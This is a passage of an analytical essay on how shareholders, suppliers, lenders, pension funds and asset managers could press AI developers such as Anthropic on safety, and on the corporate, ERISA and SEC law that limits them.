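Anthropic depends heavily on such companies. When it announced a funding round, it said it had agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity and with Google and Broadcom for another five, and that it rented chips in SpaceX's data centres. It also agreed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft. In the same deal, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025).

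These investments bring almost no votes. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, but they hold Class N shares, which don't vote on general matters. The suppliers' power comes from their contracts, which determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. For example, AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips.

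A supplier could add safety requirements to conditions like these. Suppose investors persuaded Amazon to require an independent audit before Anthropic could use another gigawatt of capacity. Anthropic would have a strong reason to accept, since it would struggle to find that much computing power elsewhere quickly. But Amazon makes money by renting out computers, so it has little reason to make a customer wait. Anthropic also uses Google's and Microsoft's clouds and could place its next order with them. A condition from Nvidia would affect more developers, though Google designs its own AI chips and Anthropic uses those too. Zinner found no sign that any supplier had used its contractual rights to put pressure on Anthropic.

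Index funds also own part of Anthropic indirectly, through its suppliers' stakes. A fund that held 1% of Anthropic's freely traded shares after the listing owned about 0.06% of the company directly. If it also held about 1% of Amazon and Alphabet, it owned another 0.28% through them. In the earlier example, a $20 billion safety measure would then cost the fund about $68 million instead of $12 million. The fund should still support the measure, because it would gain $300 million on its other holdings.

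### Lenders and new shares

A lender should in some ways be more cautious than a shareholder. If an AI developer triples in value, its shareholders triple their money, but somebody who lent it $1 billion gets back only $1 billion plus interest. If an accident bankrupts the developer, both may lose nearly everything. A lender therefore has good reason to insist on security and audits before it lends.

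A lender has much less reason to care about harm to others than about whether the developer can repay. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals but left the developer able to pay its debts would cost the lender nothing on that loan. A pension fund that owns both the developer's bonds and shares in other companies would have to consider harm to those companies as well as the loan contract, just as it has to consider more than the developer's share price.

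Buying new shares gives investors less influence over a company than it used to. A company that needs money has to persuade investors to buy its shares, and they could ask for safety commitments in return. But index funds have to buy whatever enters their index, so they can't bargain.

Issuing new shares doesn't weaken the founders' control much either. Alphabet's Class B shares carried 58.9% of the votes in April 2026 and, according to the prospectus on Stifel's website, 58.8% after a share sale in June. At Anthropic, a share sale dilutes the founders' ordinary shares, which carry about 11% of the general vote, but the weight of their special share adjusts to stay at 50.1%. Outside buyers can get more of the company's future profits but not a majority of its votes.

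Anthropic won't urgently need money soon. It kept about $117 billion from the listing and the private share sale, and about $71 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after September. It will probably need investors again later, because its commitments total roughly $900 billion and The Irish Times reports that it expects to burn through hundreds of billions of dollars in its first two years as a listed company. Lenders and buyers of new shares will have the most influence when Anthropic's cash runs low, and the least if AI profits arrive before then.

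### Supporting regulation

A law applies to a company regardless of who controls its votes. A pension fund that can't outvote Musk at his company or buy OpenAI's shares can still tell legislators that it wants both companies audited. Regulation also deals with the waterbed problem, at least within one country.

Funds can do part of this work through companies they own. Many companies lobby governments, and shareholders can ask whether the lobbying matches what the executives say in public. For example, after Musk agreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace in September, investors could have asked SpaceX whether its lobbyists would support the necessary laws. Musk could have refused, but legislators would have learned something from that too.

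Investors cannot vote in a legislature, and AI companies have far more experts and a more direct interest in what it decides. But pension funds have the advantage of representing millions of savers and owning shares in the banks, hospitals and power companies that an AI accident could damage. A fund that can explain what such an accident would cost those companies gives politicians information that an AI developer might prefer not to emphasise.

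### Whether climate stewardship changed companies

Investors have pressed companies on climate change for much longer than on AI, so climate offers the best evidence on whether this kind of pressure works. *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (Azar, Duro, Kadach and Ormazabal, 2021) found that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street mainly contacted large companies with high emissions in which they held big stakes, roughly as universal owner theory predicts.

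The economists also found that, among companies in an MSCI index, those in which the three managers held more shares tended to have lower emissions afterwards. This link grew stronger in the later years of the study, as the managers made public commitments on environmental and social issues.

The timing is consistent with the managers' pressure having worked, but there are other possible explanations. Companies with more index fund ownership may also face stricter regulators or more demanding customers, and these pressures grew over the same years. A company can also cut its own emissions by selling a power plant to a buyer that keeps running it. The study is decent evidence that ownership by big managers is associated with lower emissions, but weaker evidence that the managers caused the cuts or that total emissions fell.

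The most famous campaign took place at ExxonMobil in 2021. Engine No. 1, a new hedge fund with about 0.02% of the shares, argued that the company had earned poor returns and had no credible plan for a world that uses less oil. It nominated four directors, and shareholders elected three of them to the twelve-member board. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street all supported at least some of its candidates.

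This was an extraordinary result for such a small investor, but its effect on the climate is much harder to judge. In January 2022 ExxonMobil announced a goal of net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, which left out the emissions from customers burning its fuel. In 2023 it agreed to buy the oil producer Pioneer Natural Resources for about $60 billion. Several rivals had already made climate pledges, so ExxonMobil might have made one without the new directors, and a single case cannot show whether it would have.

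The campaign is also poor evidence that diversified investors will sacrifice one company's profit to protect their other holdings. Engine No. 1 told shareholders that its board nominees would make ExxonMobil itself more valuable, so investors who cared only about ExxonMobil's share price also had reason to vote for them.

### Gosling's two tests

Tom Gosling, who wrote *Universal Owners and Climate Change* (Gosling, 2024) while at London Business School, doubts that investors can do very much about climate change. He thinks universal owner theory justifies a campaign only if it passes two tests:

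- Achieving the goal must have a credible link to better returns for the whole portfolio, after allowing for risk.
- Investors must plausibly be able to help achieve it.

He applies them to the popular goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C and finds problems with both. Cutting emissions that quickly would be expensive, so this goal may not be the best one for a portfolio. He also reviews the research on investors' influence and concludes that their influence is extremely limited. A fund that pursues the goal could impose costs on its savers without getting them a safer climate.

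Gosling still thinks a fund may reasonably try to make runaway warming less likely, because the harm could be so great, but that it should choose modest goals. He recommends pressing companies to go as far on climate as their own financial success allows, and supporting good climate policy. Asset owners could also put a small part of the portfolio, 5% or less, into investments that reduce climate risk. He also wants investors to include climate risks properly in their financial models.

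For AI, demands for audits and better security pass the portfolio test fairly easily because they cost much less than a long delay. An investor who thinks a year of extra research would make AI much safer can still support a one-year delay, but she can't point to solid evidence that it would pay for itself.

Investors may be better able to help prevent an AI catastrophe than a climate one, because a single AI developer could cause a catastrophe by itself. A fund that persuaded that developer to fix a serious security flaw might prevent the disaster entirely.

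ExxonMobil's shareholders had one vote per share, but shareholders in the AI developers mostly don't. A campaign like Engine No. 1's would have elected no directors at Anthropic, even if it had won every outside vote. It would also be harder to tell whether shareholder pressure had worked. Azar and his colleagues could compare emissions across many companies, but there is no equivalent measure for catastrophic AI risk, and even with one, there would be too few developers for a similar statistical study.

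AI investors may also have less time. The climate campaigns took years to gather support and then met legal attacks. In September 2026, Amodei worried that a dangerous swarm of AI agents could appear within 6 to 12 months. An investor who files a proposal today might wait most of that time just for the vote.

The ExxonMobil case suggests starting with measures that also help the developer. Better protection against theft of a model's weights is a good candidate, since a thief could use the model to attack others and to compete with the company that trained it. A founder has a selfish reason to agree, so the fund doesn't need a majority of the votes. The founder would be much harder to persuade to accept a long delay unless rivals had to delay too, and investors would need governments to require that.

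Gosling puts little weight on selling shares or leaving companies out of a portfolio, because doing so may not change much in the real world and can hurt savers' returns. The same reasoning probably applies to AI. If a pension fund sold its Alphabet shares in protest, somebody else would buy them, and Page and Brin would still have 52.7% of the votes.

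## Whether directors may manage a company for diversified shareholders

Even a founder who agreed with the pension funds might worry about a lawsuit, because directors also owe duties to shareholders who have most of their money in one AI developer. Those shareholders would bear their part of the cost of a safety measure and gain nothing through other companies. A court in Delaware, whose law governs most large American companies, ruled on these duties in a 2024 case against Meta.

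### The case against Meta

James McRitchie, a shareholder activist, sued Meta's directors, including Mark Zuckerberg and its former operating chief Sheryl Sandberg. The Shareholder Commons supported the suit, according to Ervine's *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024). McRitchie argued as follows:

1. Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are duties of loyalty and care, to "the corporation and its stockholders".
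2. Sensible investors diversify. Institutions held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares in June 2023, and the law requires many of them to diversify.
3. A diversified investor's returns depend on the whole economy much more than on Meta.
4. Meta's directors must therefore run the company in the way that is best for the economy, and they broke this duty by raising Meta's profits at the economy's expense.

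McRitchie's evidence came mostly from press reports on leaked Meta documents. For example, the company's own research had linked Instagram to worse body image in one in three teenage girls, but Meta decided not to act because it needed young users. The board had defended its record by citing $5 billion spent on safety. McRitchie pointed out that Meta spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021.

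McRitchie also accused the directors of a conflict of interest, because their own Meta shares gave them a reason to favour the company over the economy. Zuckerberg owned about $67.6 billion of Meta shares, and outside directors had to own at least $750,000 worth. The accusation mattered because courts normally apply the business judgment rule, under which they don't second-guess directors who are informed and have no conflict. Directors with a conflict may have to prove that their decision was entirely fair.

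Meta's directors admitted that they ran the company for its shareholders as investors in Meta, and replied that the law required it. Laster (2024), the judge in *James McRitchie v. Mark Zuckerberg, et al*, agreed and dismissed the case on 30 April 2024. He held that directors owe duties to shareholders only as investors in that particular company, which he calls the single-firm model. At this stage of a case a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Laster did not decide whether Meta had harmed anyone.

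### Why the court chose the single-firm model

No earlier Delaware decision had stated the rule, so Laster inferred it from how courts had decided other disputes. Takeovers are his best example. Suppose one listed company buys another for $10 billion more than its market value. An investor who owns 1% of both gains $100 million on the target and loses $100 million on the buyer, so she doesn't care about the price. Yet Delaware judges have spent decades asking whether the target's shareholders got enough. When Airgas turned down a high offer from Air Products, the court upheld the refusal without asking whether Airgas's shareholders also owned Air Products.

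The *Revlon* case of 1986 supports the same conclusion. Revlon's board favoured a buyer who had promised to support the price of the company's notes. Many of the noteholders had been shareholders weeks before, and some probably still were. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had broken their duty of loyalty, because shareholders should have received the best price for their shares. If directors can't favour a shareholder's other investment in the same company, it is hard to see why they would have to protect her investments in other companies.

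Laster also rejected the claimed conflict of interest. Delaware courts usually treat a director's shares in the company as a reason to trust her, because she gains when the other shareholders gain.

McRitchie's strongest argument was that the single-firm model encourages companies to harm others. Laster took the problem seriously but thought corporate law was the wrong way to address it. Delaware has only about a million people, and a company that disliked its rules could incorporate in another state. He also doubted that a duty to diversified shareholders would always help society. Directors with such a duty might cut output and raise prices, which would help rivals in the same portfolios but hurt customers.

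He left companies several ways to protect outsiders. Shareholders and founders can write a duty to diversified investors into the charter, the company's founding document. Laster describes three methods:

- a clause that limits the company's purpose to business that benefits diversified investors
- a limit on the powers of the company and its directors
- a direct statement that the directors owe their duties to shareholders as diversified investors

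Directors of an ordinary company may also consider harm to others if doing so makes their own company more valuable. A company that keeps damaging the economy may become a pariah, which would lower its share price. Directors are never allowed to break the law knowingly, even if the fine is smaller than the profit. If legislators required safety audits, an AI developer's board couldn't decide to skip them and pay the penalty.

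No one appears to have appealed the ruling. The Court of Chancery is a trial court, so Delaware's Supreme Court could still disagree, although Laster based his ruling on the Supreme Court's decisions. His ruling doesn't bind SpaceX, which is a Texas company, but he thinks the same approach applies in American corporate law generally.

### What directors must do and what they may do

The question in *McRitchie* was whether directors *must* serve diversified shareholders. For a universal owner, it may be enough that directors are *allowed* to. In *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), Gordon argues that they are. He accepts the result of the case but criticises the opinion for insisting too much that directors focus on the single firm.

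Gordon thinks boards already accommodate diversified shareholders. They adopt standard governance rules, such as yearly elections for all directors, even when they believe another arrangement would suit their company better. They also avoid buying unrelated businesses, even though owning a mix of businesses would make bankruptcy less likely and so help a shareholder with all her money in the company. Gordon argues that a board may likewise avoid harming outsiders. The business judgment rule would protect the directors in court, and shareholders who disagreed could vote them out.

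The opinion's wording doesn't support him very well. Laster writes that directors must consider other interests "instrumentally", as a way to increase the company's value. On that wording, directors who knowingly gave up $20 billion of their company's value to protect other companies would break their duty. Laster also says that if McRitchie had been right about the law, Meta's directors might have acted in bad faith by pursuing the wrong goal, and the charter clause that shields them from damages wouldn't have applied. Presumably the same would be true of directors who pursue the portfolio's interests when the law requires them to pursue the company's.

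But the opinion also distinguishes between what directors should do and how closely a court will review their decisions. Laster summarises Gordon's earlier argument that the business judgment rule would protect directors who took a portfolio view, and he doesn't reject it. Gordon is therefore probably right that directors would win most lawsuits, even if their duty is stricter than he would like. The result would depend largely on the reasons recorded in the minutes. A board would be fairly safe if it recorded a delay as protection for the company's long-term value, but would risk liability if it recorded accepting an expected loss of $20 billion for the sake of its shareholders' other investments.

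The law is much friendlier to shareholders who *ask*. At Meta's 2022 meeting, one proposal requested a report on how the company's pursuit of profit threatened the returns of diversified shareholders. The board opposed it, but nothing in Laster's opinion suggests that the request was improper. An ordinary shareholder may generally vote in her own interest, including her interest in other companies. A controlling shareholder has less freedom, because he may not knowingly use his votes to harm the company or the minority. (Pension funds and asset managers also owe duties to their own members and clients, which are a separate matter.)

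### Shareholders who own only one company

The law professors Kahan and Rock, in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs* (2023), are pessimistic about measures that lower one company's value to raise the value of the portfolio. They argue that the single-firm focus runs through all of corporate law, and Laster borrowed the phrase "deep architecture" from them. They also describe corporate law as "egalitarian", because directors are supposed to act for all the shareholders.

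A costly safety measure affects shareholders very differently depending on what else they own. Suppose an employee has $1 million in an AI developer worth $1 trillion and owns nothing else. A measure that takes $20 billion off the developer's value costs her $20,000. In the earlier example, an owner of 1% of every company loses $200 million on the developer but gains $300 million elsewhere. If directors adopt the measure because diversified owners gain overall, the employee loses money for those owners' benefit.

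Kahan and Rock expect that the more effectively large investors restrain companies together, the greater the risk of liability. They therefore predict that investors will act alone and present each demand as good for the company itself. They doubt this can achieve much on climate, because nobody could plausibly claim that deep cuts in oil production are good for an oil company. The prediction fits AI reasonably well so far, since investors rarely mention their other holdings in public demands on AI developers.

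*Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) raises the waterbed problem. If ExxonMobil and Chevron pumped less oil, state-owned and independent producers would probably pump more, and in the paper's words, "the only question is the size of the response".

### Gordon's reply

Gordon answered in 2023 that courts have never held companies to a strict single-firm focus. His main example is *Sinclair Oil v. Levien*, a 1971 Delaware Supreme Court case. Sinclair controlled a Venezuelan subsidiary that also had outside shareholders. It made the subsidiary pay out nearly all its profits as dividends, then used its own portion to look for oil elsewhere. The subsidiary had too little cash left to do the same. The court allowed the dividends under the business judgment rule because every share received the same amount.

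In *Mendel v. Carroll* (1994), the family that controlled Katy Industries had offered to buy out the other shareholders at $25.75 a share. An outside group then offered $27.80 for all the shares and asked the board for an option that would dilute the family's control. The court refused to order the board to grant the option, although the public shareholders would have gained from the higher bid. Gordon asks why, if directors may accommodate a controlling family, they may not accommodate diversified investors who own most of the shares.

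*Sinclair* is a weaker precedent than he suggests. The outside shareholders in that case received the same dividend per share as Sinclair and could invest the money wherever they liked, whereas the employee in the example receives nothing for her $20,000.

Gordon's better answer to a shareholder who objects to a board managing for diversified owners draws on *Corwin v. KKR* (2015), in which the court noted that investors had known about an unusual control arrangement all along. Anyone who buys shares in a large listed company can likewise find out that diversified funds own most of it, and shouldn't be surprised if the board listens to them. That answer wouldn't satisfy someone who bought shares long before index funds became so large.

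Gordon's closest comparison to AI is Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed in 2008. Its failure damaged diversified shareholders' other holdings, and he thinks such shareholders should be free to elect directors who promise to take fewer risks. He concedes that if ExxonMobil cut its oil production, a foreign producer could replace the lost output, but he sees this as a practical reason for investors not to support a cut rather than a legal barrier.

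Gordon's argument works less well where a founder controls the votes, because it depends on directors listening to the majority owners and on shareholders being able to remove directors who go too far. At Meta, the freedom he describes would protect a cautious board only as long as Zuckerberg agreed with the board.

### Which safety measures create a conflict

Better protection for a model's weights creates no conflict between the interests of the company and those of its diversified shareholders, because a theft could ruin the developer as well as harm others. A conflict arises when a safety measure costs the company more than it saves.

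In the earlier example, an incident would cost other listed companies $6 trillion, and a measure cuts the chance of it by 0.5 percentage points. Suppose the incident would also destroy the developer's entire value of $1 trillion. The measure is then worth $5 billion to the developer and $30 billion to the other companies.

| Cost of the measure | Developer | Owner of 1% of every company | May the developer's directors adopt it? |
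|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $5 billion | Gains | Gains | Yes |
| $5 billion to $35 billion | Loses | Gains | Gordon says yes; Laster's wording suggests no |
| More than $35 billion | Loses | Loses | Not for either reason |

In practice, nobody can measure a fall of 0.5 percentage points in the chance of a catastrophe. If the directors honestly believed that the safety measure would lower the chance by 2 points, it would be worth $20 billion to their own company, and they could justify spending that much without considering shareholders' other holdings. Even under the single-firm model, uncertainty about AI risk therefore gives a careful board wide discretion to spend on safety, but it also allows a reckless board that puts the risk near zero to spend nothing.

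In a related argument about climate, Gordon says that directors may choose the period over which they measure value, and could reasonably want to prevent a disaster that would also ruin their own company. This argument is stronger for AI than for oil, because an AI developer that makes its model safer may prevent an accident that would have destroyed the company, whereas an oil company that cuts its emissions hardly changes the climate it will face.

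The hardest case to justify is a delay that loses business to a rival. In the earlier example, the developer delays a model and loses $30 billion of business to a rival. An index fund may break even, but the developer's shareholders, considered only as holders of its stock, lose $30 billion. They may be no safer, either, if the rival skips the same safety tests. To justify the delay under the single-firm model, the directors would have to expect some other benefit, such as more trust from customers or less trouble with future regulation.

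Under *Revlon*, once the directors of an ordinary company decide to sell it for cash, they must seek the best price for shareholders. They couldn't choose a lower bid on the ground that the bidder would handle dangerous models more carefully.

### What changes at a public benefit corporation

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose charter names a public benefit. Delaware law requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. Anthropic has described its benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity.

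This largely removes the legal problem for a careful board. Anthropic's directors may accept a loss for shareholders to protect a hospital or a power company, without having to show that the decision will benefit Anthropic later. They must also consider people universal owner theory leaves out, such as an uninsured family that loses its restaurant.

The duty to balance is a much weaker way to force a board to be careful. The law doesn't set how much weight each interest should get, and Anthropic's directors could argue that staying at the frontier is itself good for humanity. A court will generally accept a decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it.

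Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. At a listed company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A pension fund with $2 billion invested directly across the world's stock markets would own $2 million worth of Anthropic shares if the company made up 0.1% of its holdings. People who own no shares can't enforce the duty even if the company's models have harmed them, although they might be able to claim damages under other laws.

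Shareholders who think the board is too careful can use the same right. An Anthropic employee with $2 million of shares could claim that the board gave too little weight to shareholders' financial interests when it chose a long delay. The court would defer to the board as much as it would in the pension fund's case.

Ervine notes that Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, has supported a federal requirement that public companies become public benefit corporations and give workers a role in their governance. This requirement would give Meta's directors the same freedom as Anthropic's, but Meta's directors would still answer to Zuckerberg. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace directors it has chosen without proving in court that they struck the wrong balance.

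## What the law allows pension funds and asset managers to do

Pension trustees and fund managers serve savers, who own small stakes in thousands of companies. The court decided the Meta case using the single-firm model, which binds company directors, so it doesn't stop a pension fund from considering its whole portfolio.

### Trading a loss for a larger gain

Anyone who manages other people's savings is a fiduciary and owes them two main duties, loyalty and prudence. A loyal fiduciary acts for the savers rather than for herself, her employer or a cause she believes in. A prudent one takes the care a competent professional would take, for example by studying the facts and comparing costs with benefits. Courts judge prudence mainly by how the fiduciary reached her decision, so a fund that researched an investment properly and then lost money has usually done nothing wrong.

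Under American law, the standard for a trustee's investments has long applied to the portfolio as a whole. A trustee may buy a volatile share that would be reckless as a sole investment, provided it suits the rest of the portfolio. By the same logic, a fund should be able to accept a loss on one holding for a larger gain on the others. In the earlier example, an owner of 1% of every company gains a net $100 million from the safety measure, even after its loss on the AI developer. A fund in that position owes no duty to the developer's other shareholders.

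No court seems to have ruled on exactly this trade, but an English judge rejected a similar argument in *Cowan v Scargill* (1984). The union trustees of the mineworkers' pension fund wanted to stop it from investing abroad or in energy industries that competed with coal. They argued partly that a stronger British coal industry would benefit the fund's members. The judge held that trustees must normally seek the best financial return, and that the supposed benefit was far too speculative and remote. An AI safety campaign could meet the same objection, and to answer it the fund would need evidence that AI could damage its portfolio and that its pressure has a realistic chance of reducing the danger.

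### Private pensions under ERISA

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) covers most workplace pensions in the American private sector, including 401(k) plans, in which workers choose from a menu of funds. It requires fiduciaries to act solely in the members' interest and for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits. In *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), the Supreme Court held that "benefits" means financial benefits such as retirement income. Fiduciaries therefore can't count the value of members' lives when they decide how much return to give up for safer AI.

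The Labor Department, which enforces ERISA, wrote rules on environmental, social and governance (ESG) investing in 2020 and 2022 and proposed another on 23 November 2026. Under the 2022 rule, fiduciaries may consider ESG factors that affect risk and return. If investments serve the plan's financial interests equally well, fiduciaries may also choose between them based on social benefits.

The Department of Labor has proposed requiring fiduciaries to act "with the exclusive purpose of maximizing" members' financial benefits, according to National Law Review's *DOL Proposes Changes to ERISA Investment Rules*. The proposal would abolish the tiebreaker, which even the department's 2020 rule kept in some form, according to K&L Gates' *DOL Takes Another Swing At ESG* (2026). It would also apply the new standard to shareholder votes and meetings with companies. The public can comment until 25 January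 2027, and the 2022 rule stays in force until the department adopts a final rule.

A proposed Labor Department rule would bar 401(k) fiduciaries from using non-financial benefits as tiebreakers, and officials expect ESG funds to become a rare choice for workplace plans, according to *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries* (Almazora, 2026). The shareholder group As You Sow opposes the change in *Proposed Labor Department ERISA Rule Puts Politics Ahead of Workers’ Retirement Security* (2026). The proposal threatens universal owner theory less than it threatens ESG funds, because fiduciaries could still consider anything they reasonably think affects risk and return. A power company's losses in an AI accident, for example, are financial losses to a plan that owns its shares. A duty to maximise benefits might even support cheap safety measures. But when the financial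 case is evenly balanced, a plan could no longer choose a safety measure for the sake of people outside the portfolio.

Cost is a bigger obstacle for most plans. The department would restore a statement that fiduciaries need not vote every share and require them to consider the cost of exercising shareholder rights. A company pension plan with $10 billion in shares owns 0.01% of a $100 trillion market, so it would gain about $1 million from the measure in the example. If a campaign had a one in twenty chance of success, the expected gain would be $50,000, which wouldn't pay for one specialist. Voting for another investor's proposal costs almost nothing and is much easier to defend.

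The fund's stated reasons strongly affect its legal risk. According to Morgan Lewis' *Summer 2026 ESG Investing Update* (2026), the department told its investigators in April to concentrate on disloyalty, including the pursuit of "ESG objectives", and generally not to second-guess fiduciaries who followed a careful process. A plan is fairly well protected if it keeps a written estimate of what an AI accident would cost its portfolio, but it risks an investigation if it announces that it is acting for humanity.

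Members can also sue. In *Spence v. American Airlines*, a Texas judge ruled in January 2025 that the airline had been disloyal to members of its retirement plan by letting BlackRock's ESG goals influence how it ran the plan. The case concerned ordinary funds, and much of it focused on how BlackRock voted the funds' shares. The judge later found that the members had proved no financial loss and awarded no damages. Morgan Lewis reports that in March 2026 a member of another company's plan sued for the opposite reason, claiming that its fiduciaries had chosen a fund that ignored climate risk. A member could one day make the same complaint about AI risk, though she would struggle to prove how much money she had lost.

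### Public pension funds

ERISA doesn't cover state and city pension funds. State constitutions and statutes set their duties, usually in words similar to ERISA's. California's constitution, for example, puts a pension board's duty to its members above any other duty.

Some states have added limits on non-financial aims. Under a 2023 Florida law, public pension funds may consider only "pecuniary" factors, meaning those a board prudently expects to materially affect an investment's risk or return. The definition excludes furthering social, political or ideological interests. Tennessee's new law likewise requires proxy advisers and other fiduciaries that serve the state's public funds to base their decisions on financial factors.

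A universal owner's argument should pass these tests because it is about financial returns. But a Florida official could object that the law refers to the return of "an investment", and that safety audits lower the developer's return. The fund would reply that the audits protect its other investments. Nobody knows which reading a court would prefer, so a cautious board would look for reasons why audits also help the developer.

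Other states punish managers for their policies. Texas keeps a list of financial companies that "boycott" energy companies, and public bodies there generally may not invest in or contract with them. A federal court struck down the law in February 2026, but in May an appeals court let Texas enforce it while the appeal continues. The law doesn't cover pressure on AI developers, but it shows managers that they can lose public business over a stewardship policy a state dislikes.

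The duty of loyalty can also protect a fund from politicians. In April, the Oklahoma Supreme Court ruled that a similar law was unconstitutional when applied to the state employees' pension fund. Companies on the state's blacklist managed more than 60% of the fund's assets, and leaving them would have cost retirees money. The court held that the law interfered with the fund's duty to act solely in its members' interest (Morgan Lewis). A fund with a sound financial case for AI safety could use the same argument against a law that required it to stay silent.

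### Britain and the European Union

British trustees also have to put financial returns first, but their regulators are more open to trustees considering long-term and economy-wide risks. Since 2019, most workplace schemes have had to publish policies on financially material considerations, including ESG factors, and on stewardship.

In 2014, Britain's Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, suggested a test for when pension trustees may act on non-financial concerns. They may do so if they have good reason to think members share the concern and if acting on it doesn't risk significant financial harm to the fund. A British scheme whose members fear that humans will lose control of AI could therefore support inexpensive audits even if it couldn't show a gain to its portfolio. American pension funds governed by ERISA don't have this freedom.

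In the EU, the 2016 directive on workplace pensions requires member states to let funds consider the long-term effects of their investments on ESG factors. A separate directive requires institutional investors to publish an engagement policy or explain why they have none. Neither directive obliges a fund to pressure AI developers.

*A Legal Framework for Impact* (2021), which the law firm Freshfields wrote for PRI, UNEP FI and the Generation Foundation, compared eleven jurisdictions, including Britain, the EU and the United States. It concluded that investors will probably have a duty to consider pursuing a social goal when doing so could help them meet their financial objectives. The law gives much less support to pursuing a social goal for its own sake. Universal owner theory is almost entirely about social goals that investors pursue to protect their returns.

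This duty requires funds to consider acting, which many have not yet done. The UK Sustainable Investment and Finance Association complains that asset managers often overlook risks such as climate change and AI, according to IPE, a pensions news service. The association wants pension funds to write these risks into their investment objectives.

### Managers who may now stay silent

In December 2026, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* to restate managers' duty to serve each client separately. A manager must understand the client's objectives and vote in that client's best interest. A manager voting for a world index fund can therefore weigh an AI developer's loss against gains elsewhere in the fund.

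The same guidance makes it easier for managers not to vote. An index fund and its manager can agree that the manager will never vote, will always abstain, or will vote only on large matters such as mergers. According to K&L Gates' *Proxy Voting Gets An Opt-Out Button* (2026), the manager can also let the fund's investors decide, or use "mirror" voting, which copies how other shareholders voted. All these arrangements require full disclosure and the client's informed consent.

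They can produce different results. Suppose index managers hold 20% of the shares at a meeting, and 60% of the other shares support a proposal for safety audits:

| What the index managers do | Support for the proposal |
|---|---|
| Stay away | 60% |
| Copy the other shareholders | 60% |
| Abstain | 48% |

Under Delaware's default rule, a proposal needs a majority of the shares present, so an abstention works like a vote against it.

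SEC chairman Paul Atkins said it was "time to break with the status quo" of voting every share, according to Bloomberg's *SEC urges BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street to advise clients on proxy votes* (2026). I think permission to do nothing is a bigger problem for AI stewardship than any of the bans, because managers already have little to gain from campaigns.

### The price of pressing a company

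An investor with more than 5% of a company's publicly traded voting shares must report this to the SEC. Cleary Gottlieb's *New SEC Staff Guidance on “Passive Investor” Status for Schedule 13G* explains that the investor must file the long Schedule 13D unless it qualifies as passive and can use the short Schedule 13G. To qualify, it must not be trying to change or influence control of the company.

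Losing passive status is a serious burden for an index manager. It would have to file within five business days, describe its plans for the company and keep the filing up to date. It also couldn't vote its shares or buy more until ten days after filing, although its funds may need to buy every day to track their indices. Fines for late filing are a smaller threat. A trust in Elon Musk's name paid $1.5 million in 2026 over his late disclosure of Twitter shares, the largest penalty of its kind. The SEC estimated that the delay had saved him about $150 million (Ben-Ami, Glusband and Davis, 2026, *Schedule 13D and 13G*).

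In February 2025, SEC staff described when an investor's discussions with management become pressure. According to McDermott's *New Schedule 13D/G C&DIs Published by SEC Staff Regarding Shareholder Engagement*, an investor can discuss social or public interest issues with management and stay passive, but it risks losing that status if it makes its support for directors conditional on a change in policy. Mondaq's *New Schedule 13D And 13G CFIs* (2026) reports that some investors cut back on meetings for a while, then returned with written agendas and disclaimers.

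On 2 September 2026, SEC staff clarified that an investor doesn't lose passive status merely by attending a meeting the company requested, sharing its views with someone seeking votes, or asking the company to explain its public statements. Mondaq's *SEC Staff Clarifies Schedule 13G Implications Of Shareholder Engagement* (2026) stresses that expressing a view is still different from pressing for a specific result.

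The 5% threshold applies to each class of shares. BlackRock has only 2.5% of all votes at Alphabet, but Class A shares carry about 41% of the votes, so it holds roughly 6% of that class. By contrast, even if index funds bought 29% of the shares Anthropic sold in November, they would for now together own less than 4% of its ordinary shares.

Pension funds rarely own 5% of a giant company, but the SEC can add together the holdings of investors who act as a group. On 7 October 2026, it published a report on members of Climate Action 100+ and the 2021 vote at ExxonMobil. It took no enforcement action but expressed "serious concerns", according to Legal 500's *SEC Issues Section 21(a) Report On Investor Coalitions* (2026). A coalition that alerts members to particular votes and pressures those who disagree may create an implied agreement, even if its members deny being a group. The SEC applies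 this view to any similar coalition, which would include one on AI.

### Shareholder proposals without a referee

Rule 14a-8 requires companies to include qualifying shareholder proposals in their voting materials. To qualify, a shareholder must have held at least $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one year. An investor who bought Anthropic shares at the listing can't qualify until November 2027, in time for a 2028 meeting at the earliest.

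The rule may not last that long. On 16 September 2026, the SEC proposed abolishing it because, according to the agency's fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), the rule exceeds its authority. Whether a proposal gets printed would then depend on state law and each company's own documents. A&O Shearman, in *Filling The Void* (2026), says a court would probably have to settle whether the SEC is right about its authority, and doesn't expect a final decision to affect the 2027 season.

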